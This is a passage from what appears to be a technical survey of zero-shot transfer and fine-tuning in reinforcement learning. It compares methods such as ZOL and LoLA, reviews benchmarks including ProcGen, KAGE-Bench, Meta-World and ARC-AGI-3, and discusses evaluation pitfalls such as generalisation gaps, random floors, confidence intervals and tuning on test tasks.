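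Pretraining data therefore affect fine-tuning as well as zero-shot reuse. Under the break-even rule, fine-tuning can add the most when the zero-shot agent is weak, because $J_0$ is low. But if the agent is weak because its pretraining data were poor, fine-tuning may also be slow, and training from scratch can work just as well.

### Improving the task vector without practice

If the model already contains a better policy, an agent may be able to find it without any interaction. In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) do this with ZOL, which estimates the return of each candidate policy from recorded data.

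Estimating a policy's average reward is difficult because the data come from another policy, which visited different states. Suppose 90% of the recorded states are in a corridor, where the reward is 0, and 10% are in a garden, where it is 1. A candidate policy would spend half its time in each. To estimate its average reward, ZOL gives each corridor state a weight of 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, and each garden state a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted average is $0.1 \times 5 \times 1 = 0.5$, which matches the candidate's true average reward.

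Computing such weights normally requires a separate optimisation for every policy. Asadulaev and colleagues show that an FB model already contains them:

$$w_z(s) \approx (1-\gamma)\, \mu_z^\top B(s)$$

Here $\mu_z$ is the average of the forward vectors $F$ over the task's starting states, and $B(s)$ is the backward vector of the recorded state. ZOL adjusts $z$ by gradient ascent to raise the weighted reward, usually for 100 or 200 steps. Penalties keep $z$ close to its starting value and prevent extreme weights, because the search would otherwise exploit errors in the weights. The agent takes no steps on the new task, but ZOL, like FB, needs states with known rewards.

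On 16 tasks with the smaller robots, ZOL raised FB's average return from 593 to 627. The paper reports a 10.03% improvement, which is the average of the 16 percentage gains. The average return itself rose by 5.9%. Two tasks on which FB did badly account for much of the larger figure. On one of them, making the cheetah run, the return rose from 125 to 190.

Asadulaev and colleagues also ran ReLA and LoLA for 300 episodes per task:

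| Method | Practice on the new task | Average return, 16 robot tasks | Average success, mazes and manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB, zero-shot | None | 593 | 45% |
| ZOL | None | 627 | 47% |
| LoLA | 300 episodes | 617 | 42% |
| ReLA | 300 episodes | 586 | 39% |

Practice brought little or no improvement in this comparison. LoLA gained 4% on the robot tasks and ReLA lost 1%, far below the gains that Sikchi and colleagues had found with the same kinds of robot. On one task, making the walker walk, FB scored 922 and ReLA 590. LoLA and ReLA both scored below FB in the mazes and manipulation tasks, where rewards are rare and a few hundred episodes may contain hardly any.

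Differences in implementation may explain some of the gap. Asadulaev and colleagues say their LoLA is based on TD3 and give learning rates for an actor and a critic, whereas the original trains no critic. Still, the comparison suggests that the gains of 10–40% depend on details that another group can easily get wrong.

ZOL's gains deserve similar caution. For the main results, Asadulaev and colleagues list the best settings for each task separately. When they tried 72 combinations of settings across all 16 tasks, the average return was about 595, barely above FB's 593. They take the small differences between settings as a sign of robustness. But unless the two tests differed in some other way, most of the improvement came from choosing settings for each task. Making that choice by running the policy on the new task means practising on it, so the transfer is no longer zero-shot.

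On the humanoid, ZOL raised the return on 31 of the 45 tasks and lowered it on 14. The average return rose from about 164 to 169, and one task accounted for four-fifths of the total gain. In that task, the humanoid had to hold one arm high and the other low, and the return rose from 43 to 241. FB-CPR had evidently selected the wrong behaviour, which ZOL corrected. In another task, a full split, the return fell from 132 to 53.

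ZOL can correct a poor choice of $z$, but it can't recover information the representation has lost, because it computes the weights from the same $F$ and $B$ that produced the original vector. If $B$ gives a good square and a bad square the same vector, ZOL must give them the same weight, so, like FB, it can't distinguish them. Practice on the task can, at least in principle, recover the lost information because it brings in new data.

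### Fine-tuning from one-step FB

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned whole policies and got much better results than Sikchi and colleagues did. They started TD3 from the zero-shot policy of one-step FB and trained it for 1 million steps without the pretraining data. By their measure, this was 40% more sample-efficient than starting from ordinary FB and 2.25 times as sample-efficient as training from scratch. They tested only two tasks, a quadruped that jumps and a robot arm that opens a drawer and a window.

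The fine-tuned policies finished at the level where TD3 plateaus when trained from scratch, so pretraining saved time but did not produce a better final policy.

Zheng and colleagues saw no drop at the start of fine-tuning and suggest that discarding the pretraining data helps to explain this. Sikchi and colleagues, however, say that fine-tuning without the old data causes a significant drop. The two groups used different models and tasks, so they could both be right about their own experiments. But Zheng and colleagues tested their policies only once every 100,000 steps, and could have missed a drop if an agent lost most of its return in the first 20,000 steps and regained it by the next test. Sikchi and colleagues ran their experiments on these robots for 300,000 steps in total, and the drop happened near the beginning.

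A brief collapse in performance matters a great deal to the owner of a working robot, even if the learning curve looks smooth afterwards. The break-even rule includes the collapse in $A$, the average return during fine-tuning, but none of these papers reports $A$ as a number.

### Budgets and scores

The table lists the pretraining, adaptation and scores for the main experiments. A dash marks a figure the paper doesn't state for that experiment, often because it shows only a curve or a percentage gain. Returns are out of 1,000 for the smaller robots and out of 300 for the humanoid. Only the scores from Asadulaev and colleagues allow a direct comparison before and after adaptation.

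| Experiment | Pretraining | Adaptation per task | Zero-shot score | Adapted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandi and colleagues, CoinRun | 100 million steps | 2 million steps | – | – |
| Mandi and colleagues, RLBench | 24 hours on four graphics cards | 9 hours | 21% (0% to 63%) | – |
| Mandi and colleagues, Atari | 1 million steps | 100,000 steps | – | – |
| Sikchi and colleagues, LoLA, smaller robots | – | 20,000 steps | – | About 10% higher |
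| Sikchi and colleagues, LoLA, humanoid | 30 million steps | 6,000 steps | – | About 40% higher |
| Jeen, practice on the task | – | 250,000 steps | – | No consistent gain |
| Asadulaev and colleagues, ZOL, smaller robots | – | No steps | 593 | 627 |
| Asadulaev and colleagues, LoLA, smaller robots | – | 300 episodes | 593 | 617 |
| Asadulaev and colleagues, ReLA, smaller robots | – | 300 episodes | 593 | 586 |
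| Asadulaev and colleagues, ZOL, humanoid | 30 million steps | No steps | 164 | 169 |
| Zheng and colleagues, jumping quadruped | 5 million recorded steps | 1 million steps | 645 (average of four quadruped tasks) | – |

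## The benchmark environments

Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare, partly because the benchmarks test such different things. One changes only the background colour at test time, while another requires an agent that has learned to close a drawer to open one. A benchmark combines a family of tasks with a protocol, which sets the training tasks, the test tasks and how much practice the agent gets on each. The same environment can therefore provide an easy test or a very hard one, depending on the protocol.

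### Levels from a generator

ProcGen, released in 2020, consists of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels. In the standard protocol, an agent trains on 200 levels of one game for 25 million steps, then plays levels from the full range without further training. In the maze game, for example, a mouse looks for cheese, and each task is a maze with a different layout. The goal and the controls stay the same, so ProcGen tests zero-shot transfer to new levels from the same distribution. This is still a meaningful test because an agent can memorise the 200 training levels.

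Many other generated environments let the agent train on almost every level and hold out a few random seeds for testing. Kirk and colleagues consider this a weak test of generalisation that does little more than rule out memorising. They still think it should be the minimum standard for reinforcement learning in general, because researchers used to test agents on their training levels.

XLand-MiniGrid and Kinetix generate much more than layouts. XLand-MiniGrid is a grid-world environment inspired by the 3D world in which DeepMind trained AdA. Each task has its own goal and its own rules for what happens when objects meet, and the largest ready-made sets contain three million tasks. In a training task, a ball and a square might turn into a key when the agent puts them side by side, and the agent is rewarded for picking up the key. A test task might instead combine a pyramid and a star, and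 reward the agent for placing the result next to a ball. The agent sees neither the rules nor the goal and needs several attempts to work them out, so the benchmark mainly measures how well it adapts by remembering earlier attempts.

Kinetix is one of the few benchmarks that measure both zero-shot transfer and fine-tuning. Its tasks are two-dimensional machines made of shapes, joints and motors, and the goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. The training machines are assembled at random, while the test machines, such as a walking robot, are designed by people. In 2024, its designers found that an agent trained on the random machines could solve some of the hand-made ones zero-shot. Fine-tuning this agent on a hand-made task also worked much better than training from scratch.

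### What a random seed hides

Kirk and colleagues object to benchmarks in which researchers can choose only the seed, which sets the layout, enemies and colours together. If an agent scores 8 on its training levels and 5 on new ones, any of these could explain the difference. Researchers can't hold out every level with more than five enemies, for example, without first finding out what each seed produces, so they can vary only the number of training levels. Such a benchmark measures how well an agent copes with new levels in general, but it can't show whether the agent extrapolates or combines familiar elements in new ways.

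If two features always occur together in the generated levels, adding more seeds won't show which one an agent follows. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right of the level, so no ordinary test level can show whether an agent is heading for the coin or just going right.

Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, make the same complaint about ProcGen but take the opposite approach. Their environment is a platform game in which the agent runs right and jumps over obstacles. The physics and the reward stay fixed while the designer controls what appears on the screen. The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test settings, and the two settings in each pair differ in a single visual parameter. For example, the agent trains with a black background and is tested with a purple one.

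The table shows the average success rates of a standard PPO agent trained for 25 million steps in each training setting, with ten runs per pair.

| What changes | Pairs | Success, training setting | Success, test setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 9 | 83% | 11% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 82% | 16% |
| Colour of the level layout | 1 | 86% | 32% |
| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% |
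| Distracting objects | 6 | 81% | 56% |
| The agent's own appearance | 5 | 76% | 60% |

With image filters, the agent still travelled 88% as far as it did in training but rarely finished, so measuring distance alone would have hidden most of the failure. Its success rate was far below the 59% achieved by a policy that ignores the image and always jumps to the right, though that policy earns a very poor return because the game penalises jumping.

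The background pairs also show how much variety in training matters. An agent trained only on black backgrounds lost 99% of its success rate when the background became purple, lime or indigo, while one trained on red, green and blue lost 19%.

Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a pilot study with the same kind of agent and deliberately included both mild and severe cases, so the table should not be read as a general ranking of visual changes. Rotating every hue by 180 degrees is a bigger change than swapping one cartoon character for another. They also report each run's best success rate at any point in training, selected separately for the test setting, so the test scores are optimistic.

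### The case for generated levels

Generated levels vary more widely than hand-picked factors, which include only what the designer expected to matter. KAGE-Bench's environment has 93 adjustable parameters, which would give about $10^{28}$ combinations even if each had only two settings. Its 34 pairs each change one parameter, so they don't test how changes interact. An agent might cope with a new background and with dim light separately but fail when it meets both. A generator produces such combinations without anyone having to think of them.

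Kirk and colleagues accept much of this. They say procedural generation is often the only good way to get a wide variety of starting states, and they recommend environments that combine it with factors the researcher can set. In MiniHack, for example, a researcher can specify as much of a dungeon as they like and let the generator fill in the rest.

Average return on held-out seeds is the right measure for an agent that will face more levels from the same generator. It is much less useful if the agent will face something else, in which case a test that isolates the likely change is better.

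*Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) follows something like the recommended compromise. It contains 6,000 simulated buildings, 1,000 of each of six types, in which the agent controls the heating, ventilation and air conditioning. A generator creates the buildings by varying properties such as size, insulation and climate, and 90% are used for training and 10% for testing. Because the generator varies named properties, a researcher could also train an agent on mild climates and test it on cold ones.

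The benchmark has separate settings for changes in the goal, the dynamics, the available controls and the type of building. In the simplest dynamics setting, a training task is to keep one house at 21°C through the winter, and a test task is to do the same in an unfamiliar house. Taboga and colleagues compared three kinds of agent on 100 test houses. Specialist agents, each trained on its own test house, did best. A general agent trained across many houses did worst, and a general agent that also received facts about the building, such as its floor area and age, fell in between. Both general agents usually kept the temperature close to the target but failed badly in a few houses.

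Each agent trained for 4 million five-minute steps, or about 154 simulated winters. The specialists are useful as an upper bound, but training one in a real house would take too long.

A benchmark also needs a simple baseline, as an experiment by Taboga and colleagues shows. They trained PPO agents directly on individual test buildings and compared them with a reactive controller of the kind common in real buildings. In retail stores, PPO won only 2 of 64 comparisons. The reactive controllers had the advantage of being tuned on the test buildings, but PPO had trained on those buildings too. A transferred policy could therefore match a PPO agent trained on the test building and still perform worse than a reactive controller.

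Atari games don't come with source code, so *HackAtari* (2024) changes them through the game's memory, as Blüml and colleagues did. This lets researchers alter games that many agents have already learned. An agent might train on ordinary Freeway and then play it with different colours, or train on Boxing and then play a version with altered gameplay. Some variants change the reward instead, for example to encourage peaceful play in a shooting game. An agent can't see this change on the screen, so without further information these variants suit tests of fine-tuning but not of zero-shot transfer.

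### Tasks designed by hand

Meta-World has 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, and in principle it comes closer to testing new skills. Its ML10 set has ten training tasks and five held-out test tasks, and its ML45 set has 45 training tasks and five held-out test tasks. In ML10, closing a drawer is a training task and opening one is a test task, so the agent has to pull an object that it learned to push in training.

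Neither of Meta-World's usual protocols measures zero-shot transfer to new tasks. The multi-task sets include the goal's position in the agent's observations but test the agent on its training tasks. ML10 and ML45 test it on new tasks, but they hide the goal's position and allow ten episodes of adaptation before scoring.

Some published comparisons on Meta-World were also misleading for years because the methods had trained on different rewards. At some point, the benchmark's maintainers had replaced the original reward functions without clear documentation. For picking up and placing an object, the old reward reached about 1,200 per step, while the new one stops at 10. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) reran several of the methods in *Meta-World+*. In figures published in 2024, MOORE had a success rate of 88.7% on ten training tasks, compared with 71.8% for an older method, soft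 modularisation. When both were trained with the new rewards, the apparent progress disappeared, with MOORE scoring 83.2% and soft modularisation 84.9%.

The 2025 revision offers both reward versions under explicit names, adds sets of 25 tasks and lets researchers assemble their own sets. On the held-out tasks, McLean and colleagues tested RL² and MAML, which learns starting weights that adapt in a few updates. Both methods had modest success, and MAML did about equally well with 10, 25 or 45 training tasks. McLean and colleagues suggest that even 45 tasks are too few and too different from one another. They would like benchmarks with tasks that differ by more than the position of an object's goal but don't require an entirely new skill.

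RLBench has twice as many tasks, and researchers choose their own split. In the experiments by Mandi and colleagues, an agent could train on lifting a cup and be tested on taking the lid off a saucepan. This flexibility makes RLBench useful for both zero-shot and fine-tuning experiments, but scores from different splits aren't comparable because they depend heavily on which task is held out.

MMBench, from 2026, is broader still, with 200 tasks from ten domains, including robot arms, walking robots and arcade games. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses all 200 for training, so the benchmark measures how well one network can learn many tasks rather than how well it transfers to new ones. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) introduces MMBench2, which adds ten tasks for testing transfer and 427 hours of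 recorded behaviour. An agent might train on 200 tasks, such as landing a spacecraft in LunarLander, and then be tested on one of the ten.

### Why few benchmarks change only the goal

Kirk and colleagues listed 55 environments suitable for testing generalisation. The starting state varies in 42 of them, the appearance in 29, the reward in 20 and the dynamics in 19. Ten vary only the appearance and nine only the starting state, but none varies only the reward.

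One reason is that recolouring a scene or rearranging its objects is easy, whereas a new goal needs a new reward function that someone has to write and test. The scales of such functions can differ badly, as they did in Meta-World's old rewards.

The other reason is that the agent has to find out what the new goal is. If the goal is hidden, the agent can succeed zero-shot only by luck, as in the four-by-four grid. But if the goal is given as coordinates, a picture or a written instruction, the test also measures how well the agent understands that format.

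*Building2Building* has a setting that changes only the goal. For example, an agent could be trained to hold every room at 21°C regardless of energy use, then tested on saving energy by letting empty rooms drift towards 18°C or 26°C. The agent can observe the target temperature, but its standard observations don't include how heavily the reward penalises energy use, so a zero-shot agent would have to be given that separately. Taboga and colleagues trained agents on several of these goals but did not test transfer between them.

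Benchmarks for behavioural foundation models avoid the problem by giving the agent the reward function itself, or rewards to learn from. URLB, released in 2021, tests fine-tuning. An agent explores a simulated robot's environment without rewards for up to 2 million steps, then gets 100,000 steps to learn one of 12 tasks, such as making a walker do a flip. ExORL provides recorded exploration data, and researchers now use it mainly for zero-shot tests. For example, the agent learns from a simulated cheetah's undirected movements, rather than from a training task in the usual sense, and then receives a reward for running backward.

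These tests isolate the effect of changing the goal, but they don't test the agent in new states. The recordings cover much of what the robot can do, so the agent has to find a behaviour for an unfamiliar reward under familiar physics.

ExORL averages also depend heavily on the mix of robots. In the comparison by Asadulaev and colleagues, FB averaged 593 over 16 tasks and TD-JEPA averaged 553. TD-JEPA scored much higher on the cheetah (536 to 459) and the quadruped (553 to 441), but its overall average was lower mainly because it scored 357 to FB's 662 on moving a point through a maze. Without the maze tasks, TD-JEPA would have the higher average.

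### Unknown rules and an unknown goal

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games in which the agent must work out the goal as part of the test. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click a cell. It is told only that it is playing a game and should win. People can play the 25 public games, such as vc33, to see the format. The tests use the 110 private games, which are harder and mostly rely on different mechanics from the public ones.

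In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes how it scores each level by comparing the number of actions an agent takes, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline, and later levels count for more. Exploratory actions are included in the count, so the score measures how efficiently an agent adapts during its first attempt at a game.

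The designers also checked whether the games were different enough from one another. They treated two games as probably too similar if a program that solved both was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This test is useful because it measures shared structure directly, but the threshold is lenient. If each separate solution takes 100 lines, a pair fails only if a program of 100 lines or fewer can solve both games. Two games with 80 lines in common would need about 120 and pass.

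Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. When it launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the semi-private games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. An October 2026 EconoTimes article reported 99.9% for the same model in a different test setup, adapted to the provider. In December, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, also with a provider-adapted setup. It reported 72.56% for the winner of the separate competition, whose program runs offline.

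The setup, or harness, is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game, and it determines what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long history. This change seems fair, since an agent that forgets what it has worked out can hardly adapt.

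A harness designed around particular games is more suspect. The foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the others. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

### Measuring zero-shot use and fine-tuning together

Most of these benchmarks measure either zero-shot use or adaptation:

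| Benchmark | What changes in the test | Who controls the change | What it usually measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcGen | Layout and appearance | Random seed | Zero-shot transfer |
| XLand-MiniGrid | Rules, goal and layout | Generator | Adaptation through memory |
| Kinetix | The machine and its surroundings | Generator in training, people in tests | Both |
| KAGE-Bench | One visual parameter | Designers | Zero-shot transfer |
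| *Building2Building* | Goal, dynamics, controls or building type | Generator with named properties | Zero-shot transfer so far |
| *HackAtari* | Colours, gameplay or reward | Designers | Either, depending on the experiment |
| Meta-World (ML10, ML45) | The skill and a hidden goal | Designers | Adaptation over ten episodes |
| RLBench | Objects and goal | Researchers who choose the split | Either, depending on the experiment |
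| MMBench2 | The whole task | Designers | Transfer to ten new tasks |
| URLB | Reward | Designers | Fine-tuning |
| ExORL | Reward | Designers | Zero-shot use |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Rules and goal | Game designers | Adaptation during a first attempt |

URLB and ExORL share some robots, but their scores aren't comparable. ExORL's zero-shot scores are measured before the agent has practised the task, while URLB's are measured after 100,000 steps of practice. The agents and their pretraining usually differ too.

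A proper comparison needs the zero-shot and fine-tuned scores of the same pretrained agent on each held-out task. It also needs the return during fine-tuning, measured often enough to catch a brief collapse, because the break-even rule depends on that return. The benchmark should specify what task information the agent received, whether a reward formula, a goal position or nothing. Training a fresh agent on the same task would show whether pretraining helped, provided the results also include the number of pretraining steps. Scores for random actions and a simple hand-written controller would show whether any of the agents is worth using.

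Researchers also need separate tasks for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training, which would avoid optimistic scores like those from KAGE-Bench.

*Building2Building* already has many of the necessary parts, including general agents that run unchanged in 100 unfamiliar houses, a specialist for each house and a conventional controller. The missing experiment is to fine-tune a general agent in each house for one winter (25,920 steps) and record how cold the occupants get while the agent learns.

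## What a test score says about generalisation

Researchers who train an agent on one set of tasks and test it on another often reduce the result to a single number, the generalisation gap. This is the agent's average return on the training tasks minus its average return on the held-out ones:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi)$$

A small gap between training and test return suggests that the agent will do about as well on new tasks as it did in training. Kirk and colleagues think this can be useful, because someone deploying an agent may prefer a predictable method to one with a slightly higher test return. But they recommend reporting the gap only alongside the test return.

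| Agent | Training return | Held-out return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent A | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Agent B | 9 | 7 | 2 |

The random policy has no gap between its training and test scores, so by that measure it generalises perfectly. Agent B's gap is twice agent A's, but most users would prefer B because it does better on tasks that neither agent has seen.

The gap between training and held-out returns can also be misleading when the held-out tasks are easier. Suppose random actions earn a return of 2 on the training tasks and 3 on the held-out tasks, and a trained agent earns 6 on both. The gap is 0, but training raised the agent's return by 4 on the training tasks and only 3 on the held-out tasks.

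Published scores have the same problems. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) lists eight methods' scores on training levels and new levels for all 16 ProcGen games. In Miner, ordinary PPO scored 11.3 in training and 7.8 on new levels, a gap of 3.5. LEEP's gap was only 0.8 because it had hardly learned to play, scoring 1.9 in training and 1.1 on new levels. In Starpilot, one method scored 2.6 in training and 27.9 on new levels. The other seven all did better in training, so those two figures were probably on different scales.

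### The random floor

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that a generalisation gap needs a reference point and proposes the random floor. This is the return of a policy that picks each action with equal probability, run on the same levels and with the same test code as the agent, and it takes minutes to measure.

Keshari trained PPO on eight ProcGen games for 8 million steps each, using 200 training levels and 100 held-out levels. Each game had six runs, three with a standard image encoder and three with an encoder that combines features at several scales. Each trained agent and the random policy played 384 episodes on each set of levels.

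PPO's policy assigns a probability to each of 15 actions, and an agent can use these probabilities in two ways. It can sample, so that an action with a probability of 0.3 comes up 30% of the time, or it can be greedy and always take the most probable action. Keshari tested every agent both ways. These are the average returns on the held-out levels:

| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Greedy actions |
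|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| Bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the same networks scored five times the floor when they sampled their actions and about half the floor when they chose them greedily. Greedy scores were below the floor in all six runs, so anyone who tested only greedy actions would have concluded that nothing had transferred. In Fruitbot, greedy actions scored higher than sampled ones, so no single correction converts one kind of score into the other.

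### Why the action rule matters

The most likely explanation for Miner is that greedy agents get stuck, like the DQN that kept repeating its wrong guess about an item of clothing. If an agent facing a wall gives "forward" a probability of 0.51, it never turns away when it acts greedily, but when it samples its actions it has a 97% chance of trying something else within five steps. Random actions can also be a good response to uncertainty about the task, as in the epistemic POMDP.

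Another possible cause is specific to ProcGen, where several of the 15 actions often do the same thing. If three versions of "left" have a probability of 0.2 each and "up" has 0.3, a greedy agent goes up, even though left has a total probability of 0.6. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. The return fell from 0.60 to 0.47 in Miner and from 0.45 to 0.08 in Heist. This makes getting stuck the better explanation, although he did not test it directly.

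Duplicate actions also distort the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities. High entropy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has learned little. By Keshari's thresholds, entropy was high in six of the eight games, but in four of those six the sampled agents were clearly above the floor. Actions with identical effects accounted for between 32% and 66% of the entropy in each game.

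### When longer training widens the gap

Heist pays either 0 or 10 per level, so the sampled agents completed about 29% of the held-out levels, while random play completed about 32%. Keshari also trained agents on this game for 25 million steps:

| Heist, sampled actions | Training return | Held-out return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random floor | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |
| After 8 million steps | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
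| After 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |

The agents became much better at the training levels and stayed at chance on the new ones. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the number of steps was not the only difference. However, the PPO agents of Zisselman and colleagues showed the same pattern after 25 million steps, scoring 6.1 on training levels and 2.4 on new ones.

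In Starpilot, longer training also widened the gap, from −0.23 to 2.11, but the held-out return rose from 18.35 to 27.87. A reader who saw only the gap couldn't tell this clear improvement from the failure in Heist.

A comparison of the two encoders could mislead in the same way, by suggesting that the multi-scale encoder generalises better. In Heist at 25 million steps, the standard encoder's gap was larger by 1.06, far more than chance would explain. But about a third of that difference arose because the multi-scale agents did worse in training, and both encoders' held-out returns were close to the floor.

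An agent can do much better than chance on new Heist levels. Zisselman and colleagues trained ten agents to earn reward and another to visit as many different states as possible. At test time, their method takes an action if enough of the ten agree on it, and otherwise explores for a few steps. It scored 7.4 on held-out levels, three times PPO's score.

### What twelve codebases do

Keshari also read the test code of twelve earlier ProcGen projects, released between 2019 and 2025. Eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of PPO and similar agents. In nine of them, the agents sample by default because the test code doesn't specify how to choose actions. Six report a running average over recent episodes, collected while training continued, so the score mixes results from several versions of the policy.

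Keshari found no project that measured training and test returns in different ways, and he doesn't claim that any published result is wrong. Sampling is a sensible default for a policy that still spreads probability across several actions. The risk is probably greater for users. Someone who downloads a trained agent and sets it to always take its most probable action, thinking this is more reliable, could end up with a much worse agent than the one in the paper.

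### The limits of the study

Keshari's study covers one algorithm and half of ProcGen's games, with six runs per game and about a third of the usual training. Most of the agents were weak. The two action rules gave similar results in Starpilot, where the policies were most deterministic, so the rule may matter much less for well-trained agents. Keshari wrote his analysis plan after seeing initial results. Under that plan, the results for Bigfish and Bossfight were inconclusive, because the two encoders performed very differently and six runs were too few.

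The random floor is also a low baseline. ProcGen uses a stricter one, the return of an agent trained without seeing the screen. In CoinRun that return is 5, so the sampled agents' score of 5.72 is only slightly above it, though well above the random floor of 3.28.

If a network can score above chance under one action rule and below it under another, a test score is hard to interpret without knowing the rule, even if this happens only in some games with undertrained agents. There is also little reason to leave out the chance score, since it is so easy to measure.

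### Statistics for a handful of runs

Training the same algorithm with a different random seed can produce a very different agent. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained each of its baselines 20 times on eight tasks to see how many runs are needed for a reliable average. With two runs, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean in each direction. With three runs it extended 40%, and with five, 22%. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20, because the first few runs happened to give similar results.

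The usual interval for the mean $\bar{x}$ of $n$ runs with standard deviation $s$ is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $t$ is 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten. If three runs score 4, 5 and 6, the mean is 5 and the interval runs from about 2.5 to 7.5. Ten runs with the same spread would narrow it to between 4.3 and 5.7.

This formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but they often don't. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a simple navigation task on which about 5% of DQN runs failed badly. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including no such failure ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.6$), in which case the average is too high and the interval too narrow.

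Bootstrap intervals don't assume that scores follow a bell curve. With ten runs, a computer draws ten of the scores at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages is the interval. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend a stratified version for benchmarks, which redraws the runs separately within each task. On Atari, its intervals were good with about ten runs per task but too narrow with three. Because a bootstrap only redraws observed scores, it can't account for failures that never occurred in the sample, and three identical scores give an interval of zero width.

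Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose eight runs score 0, 0, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 30. The mean is 8, which only two runs reached, while the interquartile mean is 6.5. But it would still be 6.5 if the two failed runs had scored 6. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* objects to hiding failures in this way, and considers the interquartile mean more useful for combining scores across environments. Even there, it can drop the tasks to which an agent failed to transfer, so a paper that uses it should also list the tasks on which the agent didn't beat the floor.

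More training runs don't make up for having few test tasks, because an interval over runs shows how much the score would vary if someone retrained the agent, not how much it would vary on different tasks. When Keshari compared the two encoders' held-out returns in Heist, the $p$-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 depending on the random draw of levels, so a paper that used only the draw with the lowest $p$-value could have called the difference significant.

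The score should also come from one fixed checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent that the researchers choose without looking at its test score. The highest score reached during training overstates performance, as with KAGE-Bench. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues examined two Atari algorithms, DER and CURL. CURL had the higher published score, but its protocol took a maximum. Under the same protocol, DER scored far above CURL.

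They also estimated how likely each of several ProcGen methods was, in a randomly chosen game, to beat the method it was supposed to improve on. The probability was only 50–70% for a number of the claimed improvements, and 40–50% for one.

### Tuning on the test tasks

Choosing settings by their test scores biases the reported score upwards, as choosing the best checkpoint does. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, with a true return of 5, and each measured score has random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 5.9.

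In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) found much larger effects. They chose settings with automatic tuning tools, then used them to train new agents with different random seeds. On Acrobot, a simple control task, the best settings from one tool did more than four times worse with the new seeds, and on ProcGen's Bigfish, the settings from another tool did about five times worse. Only the seeds were new, so a score from tuning on the test tasks themselves is even less trustworthy.

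Eimer and colleagues recommend tuning on the training tasks, testing with separate seeds and giving every method, including the baselines, the same tuning budget. In *CRAX*, changing one PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised three methods' rewards on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, above those of a method that had previously outperformed them. Researchers who tune only their own method can get a similar improvement from tuning alone.

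*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025), which transfers policies from simulators to real robots, calls for separate training, validation and test contexts. However, it notes that setting aside a validation group for choosing settings may leave a test that covers an unrepresentative part of the range.

### Controls for a claim of transfer

Suppose an agent trained on many tasks earns 6 on a held-out task. That number means little until other policies have played the same task:

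| Policy | Return on the held-out task |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 2 |
| Trained from scratch with the same budget | 3 |
| Trained on the nearest training task | 5.5 |
| The transferred agent | 6 |
| Trained fully on the test task | 8 |

**Random actions** give the floor. Here the transferred agent is well above it.

Comparing the transferred agent with one trained from scratch shows whether the earlier training helped, provided both get the same number of steps on the new task. A zero-shot agent gets none, and a fresh agent with no steps is an untrained network, so it is more useful to report how many steps a fresh agent needs to reach a score of 6. The fresh agent also needs proper tuning. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a new algorithm seems much better than DQN at landing a simulated spacecraft, but only because DQN uses settings meant for another task.

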